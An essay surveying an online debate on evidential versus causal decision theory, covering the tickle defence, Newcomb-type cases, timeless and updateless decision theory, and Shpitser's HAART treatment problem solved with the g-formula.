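It isn't clear that a metatickle agent would take both boxes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which the agent gradually becomes surer that it will choose whichever act currently looks better. As it becomes surer, its choice becomes weaker evidence about the million. With the usual prizes, one-boxing looks better as long as the million is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier given one-boxing than given two-boxing, since 0.1% of $1,000,000 is the $1,000 in the transparent box. An undecided agent therefore moves towards one-boxing until this difference shrinks to 0.1 points, and stops just short of certainty that it will one-box.

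Huttegger drops one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds plausible models of deliberation that do end in two-boxing. He accepts that EDT and CDT can still conflict when agents expect not to be fully effective in carrying out their decisions. Khan tests Huttegger's approach on a case in which Death predicts whether Tereza will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits for her in the predicted city. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing lowers her payoff by 1. Under naive EDT, she should stay, because Death will probably find her either way. Some causal theorists say she should flee with a probability of 0.474. Khan shows that Huttegger's approach can't bring EDT to that answer without questionable further assumptions.

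### Paying for good news

Benya_Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, accepted that the tickle defence weakens the smoking lesion as an argument against EDT, at least for an AI system that knows its own utility function. Fallenstein and a colleague, Nate, devised a case in which this knowledge makes no difference.

An EDT agent invests in the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will force the head of one company to resign, which would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher can read the agent's source code, and the agent knows that the researcher is honest and very good at predicting what it will do. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then e-mails the agent asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The e-mail explains all this but doesn't reveal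 whether there is a scandal.

Once the agent has the e-mail, paying means that there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means that there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so EDT pays. But payment doesn't prevent scandals, and agents disposed to pay lose far more overall. An agent that pays gets the e-mail in 99.6% of cases and loses about $100.2 million on average, counting the rare scandals, whereas one that refuses gets the e-mail only when there is a scandal and loses $0.6 million on average.

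In a comment, Abram Demski tried to apply the tickle defence. If the agent knows it is the type that pays, that knowledge screens off its act from the researcher's prediction, so it may as well refuse, but if it refuses, it wasn't the type that pays. Demski thought the defence fails because when the agent imagines refusing, it will probably imagine a world in which the researcher foresaw the refusal. He also described an agent that does the opposite of anything it can prove it will do. This agent can never be sure of its act in advance, so it has no tickle to notice, and it pays. He added that an agent warned early enough would block the researcher's messages, so it isn't glad of the service.

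Yuan's diagnosis does no better here. The sufficiently similar agents in this case are those with the same code who have received the same e-mail. Among them, all who refuse have a scandal and none who pay do, so the correlation is strongest in the class he recommends. The e-mail does reach a selected group, but the agent knows the selection rule and allows for it correctly, so if paying is a mistake, it isn't a mistake in updating. Yuan could appeal instead to his claim that considering an act screens off its other causes. An agent that reasoned this way would refuse to pay, but it would also take both of Newcomb's boxes.

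### More evidence, or less

Yuan didn't know what a corrected EDT would look like, and he offered his suggestions as "vague thoughts". He agreed with a comment by Stuart Armstrong that a true EDT agent has to update on all the evidence it has observed. Such an agent would use P(outcome | act, E), where E includes its desires, its past behaviour, what it knows about other people and how it came to be deliberating. The tickle is one item in E. Armstrong added that it is very unclear how to do this in practice, and Yuan inferred that nobody can be very certain what EDT recommends in a given case. This uncertainty protects EDT from the charge that it must abstain in the smoking lesion, but it also means Yuan can't promise that EDT will smoke.

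Causal networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, would give more definite answers. Judea Pearl writes do(A) for an intervention that sets A from outside and so removes the arrows leading into it. In the smoking example, an agent that uses do(smoke) calculates the same cancer risk as CDT, 14% whether it smokes or not. Yuan thought this formalized his intuition about screening off the usual causes of an act. In Newcomb's problem, though, the intervention also removes the link between the act and the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes.

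In timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's own proposal, the agent instead treats itself as settling what its decision procedure outputs, and both its act and an accurate prediction depend on that output. Yuan described this as updating on "being the kind of agent who outputs this action in this situation". The agent then expects a full box if it one-boxes, but smoking doesn't change the probability it assigns to the lesion, provided that the lesion isn't an effect of the output. These are the two answers Yuan wanted. But someone has to draw the causal network first, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the theory as incomplete where a network must include the uncertain results of computations, or computations that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly.

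A commenter who had made a similar suggestion earlier raised a difficulty for any repaired EDT. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in one of them only if it predicts that you would take just that box on seeing the money there. If you see the million, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000, so EDT recommends taking both. A reliable predictor foresees this, so EDT agents almost always find that box empty and leave with $1,000. Armstrong's advice to use all the evidence can't help, because these agents lose the million by using the evidence in front of them.

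Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Yuan also suggested but found mysterious, deals with this by not updating on what the agent sees. The agent uses its initial probabilities to pick a policy, which is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. The policy of taking one box on seeing the million earns $1,000,000, so the agent adopts it. For the same reason, it refuses to pay in Fallenstein's case. Yuan's list therefore contains two opposite remedies, since Armstrong's agent conditions on more than naive EDT does and a UDT agent on less.

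Not everyone thinks the transparent case is a problem for EDT. Schwarz calls it "insane" to leave the visible $1,000 behind, as functional decision theory recommends. Going updateless also doesn't guarantee the right answer in medical cases. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* presents its two-part agents as a case that CDT gets right and EDT gets wrong, even when EDT chooses its policy at the outset. A commenter replied that one can construct a similar case against CDT if an agent's beliefs leave out its own desires.

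Yuan's remaining candidate was AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and favours the simpler ones. AIXI treats its actions as inputs to the environment from outside, so it can't represent the smoking lesion, in which the agent is unsure about its own brain. Yuan wanted a version that models itself as part of the world, conditions on its whole history, and treats its next act as one more event, produced by a brain that might have a lesion. A commenter wondered whether this is possible, since the agent's model would have to contain a model of itself, which would contain another, and so on. The commenter didn't think this was an outright contradiction, but doubted that a human could build such a model.

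This led to an exchange about where causal knowledge comes from. One commenter cited Pearl's view that causality can't be reduced to statistics. The lesion might cause both smoking and cancer, or smoking might cause the lesion and the lesion cancer, or cancer might cause the lesion and the lesion smoking. All three fit the same table of frequencies, because in each the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. But the advice depends on which is true. If smoking caused the lesion, taking up smoking would carry a 29% risk of cancer, not 14%.

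Yuan answered that AIXI is a Bayesian agent and still has a notion of causality, because it treats its actions as inputs. Another commenter attributed this to AIXI's inability to model itself, since causality is bound to look fundamental to an agent that thinks it can "magically intervene from outside the system". The commenter suspected that an agent which correctly modelled itself as an agent could tell the three networks apart using probabilities alone. Someone proposed defining an agent as whatever can perform interventions on a network, but that would put the agent outside the network again. Yuan shared the intuition that causality should follow from correct self-modelling, but said he didn't know how to make it precise either.

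## Whether a repaired theory is still evidential

Yuan hoped that causality would follow from correct self-modelling. In the comments, Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference (the study of how to work out effects from data), posed a medical problem that he thought EDT gets wrong. He asked EDT's defenders to calculate a solution without using causal concepts.

In Shpitser's example, people who get HAART, a combination drug treatment for HIV, die more often than people who don't, because doctors give it to patients who are already very sick. Sickness is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the deaths, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. An agent that compares P(death | HAART) with P(death | no HAART) will withhold a drug that saves lives. Shpitser added that a theory that handles the confounder properly no longer uses those two probabilities,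 and that if people still call it EDT, "EDT can mean whatever you want it to mean".

Yuan replied that patients who got HAART because they were very sick are the wrong reference class for a new patient. He also protested that he couldn't give the right answer if it depended on information Shpitser had withheld. Shpitser answered that it didn't. Statisticians can often find a treatment's effect without observing the confounder, and they can in his full problem.

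### The HAART problem

In the full version, patients can get two doses. Whether a patient gets the first, A0, is random. Later, doctors check the patient's vital signs, L0, and use them to decide whether to give the second, A1. Y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The patient's underlying health affects both L0 and Y, but nobody records it. The problem is to decide which doses to give a new patient from the same population.

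An invented example shows why this is hard. Half of 2,000 patients are frail and half are robust. Vital signs are bad for all frail patients who didn't get the first dose, for half of those who did, and never for robust patients. Doctors give the second dose to 90% of patients with bad signs and 10% of the rest. The risk of death is 0.8 for frail patients, less 0.1 per dose, and 0.2 for robust ones, less 0.05 per dose. The expected numbers are these:

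| First dose | Vital signs | Second dose | Frail | Robust | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Bad | Yes | 225 | 0 | 135 | 0.60 |
| Yes | Bad | No | 25 | 0 | 17.5 | 0.70 |
| Yes | Good | Yes | 25 | 50 | 20 | 0.27 |
| Yes | Good | No | 225 | 450 | 225 | 0.33 |
| No | Bad | Yes | 450 | 0 | 315 | 0.70 |
| No | Bad | No | 50 | 0 | 40 | 0.80 |
| No | Good | Yes | 0 | 50 | 7.5 | 0.15 |
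| No | Good | No | 0 | 450 | 90 | 0.20 |

The agent sees everything except the split between frail and robust. If everyone got both doses, 35% would die, the average of 60% and 10%. If nobody got either dose, 50% would die.

The raw records show the opposite pattern. Of the 300 patients who got both doses, 155 died (0.52), compared with 130 of the 500 who got neither (0.26). The treated group did worse because 250 of its 300 patients were frail, compared with 50 of the 500 untreated patients.

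The usual remedy for a confounder is to compare patients with the same vital signs and then average over the whole population, in which 37.5% have bad signs:

Both doses: 0.375 × 0.60 + 0.625 × 0.27 ≈ 0.39

Neither dose: 0.375 × 0.80 + 0.625 × 0.20 ≈ 0.43

This favours treatment, but it makes the benefit look like about 3 percentage points when it is really 15, so a modest side effect could lead to the wrong decision. The benefit looks too small partly because the first dose improves people's vital signs, and using 37.5% for everyone removes that improvement from the comparison. Also, everyone with good signs is robust in the group without the first dose, but a third of those with good signs are frail in the group that gets it. This makes the dose look harmful among patients with good signs, although it helps every one of them.

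The right answer comes from the g-formula, which weights each kind of vital signs by how common it is after the first-dose decision in question:

Σ_L0 E[Y | A0, L0, A1] P(L0 | A0)

Both doses: 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.35

Neither dose: 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50

These are the true figures, and the calculation never uses anyone's frailty. According to Shpitser, even causal inference researchers got problems like this wrong until the late 1980s.

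### Deciding one dose at a time

A commenter, nshepperd, thought that no serious version of EDT would take its probabilities directly from the records. For example, if half the records were about hamsters, an EDT agent treating a human would ignore those. Shpitser replied that his problem involved no hamsters and asked for the answer to it.

Nshepperd then put an EDT agent in the doctors' place and let it decide one dose at a time. When it decides on the second dose, it has seen the vital signs, so it conditions on them. In the example, the second dose goes with a lower death rate in all four comparisons (0.60 against 0.70, 0.27 against 0.33, 0.70 against 0.80, and 0.15 against 0.20), so the agent gives it whatever it sees. When it decides on the first dose, it hasn't seen any vital signs, but it can foresee that it will give the second. The death rate is then 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.27 ≈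 0.35 if it gives the first dose and 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.15 ≈ 0.43 if it doesn't, so it gives both.

The g-formula also gives 0.35, and the agent reached that figure using only conditional probabilities. Shpitser had warned that conditioning on L0 spoils the estimate of the first dose's effect. This warning applies if L0 is held fixed while first doses are compared, but nshepperd's agent conditions on L0 only after observing it.

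But nshepperd's agent assumes that, among patients with the same history and vital signs, its choice of a second dose is related to death in the same way as the doctors' choices were. This holds in the example because the doctors knew nothing else about a patient's health. Suppose instead that the second dose is useless, and that doctors gave it slightly more often to patients who looked strong in some way nobody wrote down. The records could show the same death rates, and the agent would still give the second dose.

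### Different causes, same probabilities

Shpitser made this point in general terms. A graph in which a causes b and b causes c fits exactly the same probabilities as one in which c causes b and b causes a, so no amount of passive observation of these three variables can distinguish the two graphs. He said he could also draw a graph with the same independences as the HAART problem but a different causal structure, for which nshepperd's procedure would give the wrong answer. We therefore need causal knowledge to know when the procedure works.

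A simpler invented case shows how much can depend on this. Of 400 patients who took a drug, 300 had bad vital signs and 150 of those died, while 100 had good signs and 10 of those died. Of 400 who didn't take it, 100 had bad signs and 60 of those died, while 300 had good signs and 60 of those died. You must decide whether to give the drug to a new patient whose signs you can't measure, and the right choice depends on how these same figures arose. If doctors looked at the signs first and gave the drug mainly to the sick, you should average the death rates for bad and good signs over all 800 patients, and the drug cuts the death rate from 40% to 30%. If chance decided who got the drug and someone measured the signs afterwards, you should use the raw rates, and the drug raises the death rate from 30% to 40%.

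In a later discussion, Shpitser borrowed a comparison from Pearl. A complete description of a cup's surface lets you draw the cup from any angle, but it isn't enough to predict what the cup will look like after you smash it. A joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the variables' values, likewise describes the world only as it runs undisturbed.

The commenter (probably Richard Kennaway) who had pointed out that three causal graphs fit the smoking-lesion statistics concluded that every attempt to fix EDT consists of replacing observed correlations with interventions. He thought the attempts differ only in how willing their proposers are to say "do causal reasoning".

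Yuan thought that this described the mistake too narrowly. He hoped that even a naive EDT agent wouldn't use correlations from completely unrelated agents, such as ones that decide at random. He thought the hard question was what to infer from agents that are similar to you but not identical. His example was unfortunate, because patients given a treatment at random, as in a randomised trial, usually provide the best data on what it does. They resemble a new patient in how the treatment affects them, but not in how it was chosen. "Similar agents" therefore has to mean agents who respond to the treatment similarly when the question is about effects, and agents who choose similarly when the question is about what a choice reveals.

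### Where the probabilities come from

People in the thread kept confusing two questions: what a decision theory should do with the probabilities it is given, and where those probabilities should come from. A commenter eventually separated them. One view is that a decision theory takes a description of a problem and outputs an act, while the other is that it starts from a finished model.

If the theory starts from a description, it needs a standard way to turn data into a model. The commenter thought that EDT's standard way is to count what happened to people who performed the act, and that CDT's is to build a causal graph. Choosing a better reference class can improve EDT's counts, but at worst this accounts for the obvious confounders and misses the complicated ones, and at best it recreates the causal graph, in which case "we're using CDT by another name". The commenter thought that starting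 from a finished model is of little practical use, because most of the work in real decisions is building the model.

*Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory*, a post written in response to this exchange, defends the other view. It distinguishes the outcomes of past acts from the outcome of the act you are considering now. The records give you the frequencies of past outcomes, but EDT requires P(O | a), where O is the outcome of the act you are considering. Since that act hasn't happened yet, you have to estimate the probability from what you already know, and you may use a causal model to do so. The post calls this estimated EDT.

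The post also says that, with the right method of estimation, estimated EDT can describe CDT, naive EDT or UDT. Critics replied that this makes the distinction between EDT and CDT meaningless. One suggested that the post had only redescribed the calculation of expected value. The complaint is fair when applied to how the post gets CDT, because it uses P(O | do(a)) where it should use P(O | a). A causal belief can help you estimate P(O | a), but that doesn't make the two expressions interchangeable.

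Another commenter illustrated the difference with a robot and a fire alarm. The robot wants to avoid a fire, and its model contains only "fire" and "alarm". Conditional on the alarm being off, it assigns a lower probability to fire, so it switches the alarm off. A critic answered that you can surely tell an alarm you switched off from one that went quiet by itself. The first commenter agreed that adding a node for the button would fix the robot's mistake, but preferred a causal graph, because one graph covers many possible interventions and you don't have to rely on a robot's intuition.

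Statisticians have a formal counterpart of the button, called an intervention indicator, which marks whether a variable took its value in the usual way or someone set it. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, surveys ways of representing causes in graphs and suggests that the cleanest is to add these indicators to the ordinary variables. "The alarm is off" and "the alarm is off because I set it" then become different conditions, and you can write both with an ordinary conditioning bar.

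This seems to help EDT's defenders, one of whom told Shpitser that EDT uses P(this patient dies | I set the doses, data). Shpitser replied that if "I set" obeys the rules for do, this is CDT in different notation, and if it doesn't, it gives wrong answers. The defender answered that "I set" is an ordinary event, in which this agent acts, and not an operator. The distinction matters because an EDT agent's act can be correlated with earlier events, while Dawid's indicators can't, since he makes them "non-stochastic", meaning that they have no probabilities. The two readings of "I set" agree in the HAART problem, where nothing links the agent's choice to the patient's hidden health, but disagree in Newcomb's problem, where the choice is correlated with the prediction.

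### CDT by another name

A commenter under Yuan's post asked how useful it is to clarify EDT until it becomes a theory that already has another name. Nshepperd argued that P(outcome | act, observations) equals P(outcome | do(act), observations) whenever the act and the outcome have no common cause beyond what the agent has observed. In those cases, EDT and CDT give the same advice. The defenders' best answer is Newcomb's problem, where the agent's earlier state is such a common cause, so EDT one-boxes and CDT two-boxes, even if both use the same graph.

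An opponent replied with a case whose graph has the same shape. The time of morning affects when you get up and when your boss gets up, and you are late if your boss arrives first. If your earlier state counts in Newcomb's problem, staying in bed should be good news, since it suggests that it is early and your boss is still asleep. Nshepperd answered that people get up at a certain hour because they look at a clock. Someone who hasn't seen a clock can't be choosing on that basis, so the correlation doesn't apply to them. The opponent then imagined a person who wakes at random times in a dark room without a clock, yet has always been more likely to get up the later it was. Nshepperd complained that you can turn any ordinary situation into a smoking lesion by postulating mysterious correlations.

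The complaint has some force, because the hour must influence the sleeper's decision somehow, perhaps through how rested they feel. If they notice feeling rested, getting up gives them no further evidence about the time. But if the influence is hidden from them, nshepperd's agent has a reason to stay in bed and a CDT agent doesn't, so the critics can't claim both that EDT gives bad advice in this version of the case and that it is CDT renamed.

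A great deal of judgement can also go into CDT's causal graph before CDT calculates anything. The same opponent wanted CDT to recommend taking one box, and got this result by drawing an arrow from the choice to the prediction, on the grounds that perfect prediction works just like causation backwards in time. Shpitser was more cautious. He thought that CDT also fails in Newcomb's problem, because it can't represent the link between the agent's decision and the predictor's, and that TDT was the right kind of extension.

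When asked for a proof that CDT is right for problems like HAART, Shpitser listed the conditions under which he would use it. The domain must have a causal structure without loops, you must know that structure, and your utility must depend on outcomes within it. Your act must break the links from its usual causes, and the domain mustn't be so "crazy" that it calls for something like TDT. He didn't think anyone knew how to make the last condition precise. The condition about breaking links matters most for Yuan's argument. A doctor who follows the g-formula doesn't choose doses because of a patient's hidden health, but it is disputed whether a smoker's deliberation breaks the link from the lesion.

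The defenders have the better case on the definition. The formulas for EDT use the agent's own probabilities and don't require them to equal frequencies in a set of records. Using causal beliefs to form a probability doesn't turn EDT into CDT, just as using the Pythagorean theorem wouldn't turn it into what one defender called "Pythagorean Decision Theory".

But the defence takes away part of EDT's original appeal, which was that it could do without causes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* cites Bertrand Russell, who wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause". A repaired EDT still has no causes in its rule, but its user must know why the patients in the records got their doses, which is the sort of knowledge Russell hoped to do without. One defender replied that an agent could learn this, since AIXI's hypotheses include programs that carry out causal analysis. Shpitser dismissed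 this reply because nobody can run AIXI, and he wanted a procedure he could follow step by step.

### After the thread

The argument continued on other posts and was not settled. In one discussion Shpitser gave four medical problems, each with its own correct formula, and asked EDT's defenders for a single method that would solve them all without causal vocabulary. He said only one person had seriously tried, and had run out of time. Under *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory*, the poster wrote that further reading had made the difference between EDT and CDT clearer, but still thought people should concentrate on how to estimate conditional probabilities.

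Yuan does not appear to have withdrawn his argument. A comment under his post can suggest otherwise, because the commenter quotes their own earlier remark agreeing with a post's arguments "even though the OP eventually retracted them". That remark came from another thread, and it fits AlexMennen's 2011 post about King Solomon, which AlexMennen did retract. The commenter also considered the usual argument that EDT gives bad advice mistaken, and in the same remark criticised the philosophers who first used the tickle defence for going on to recommend two-boxing.
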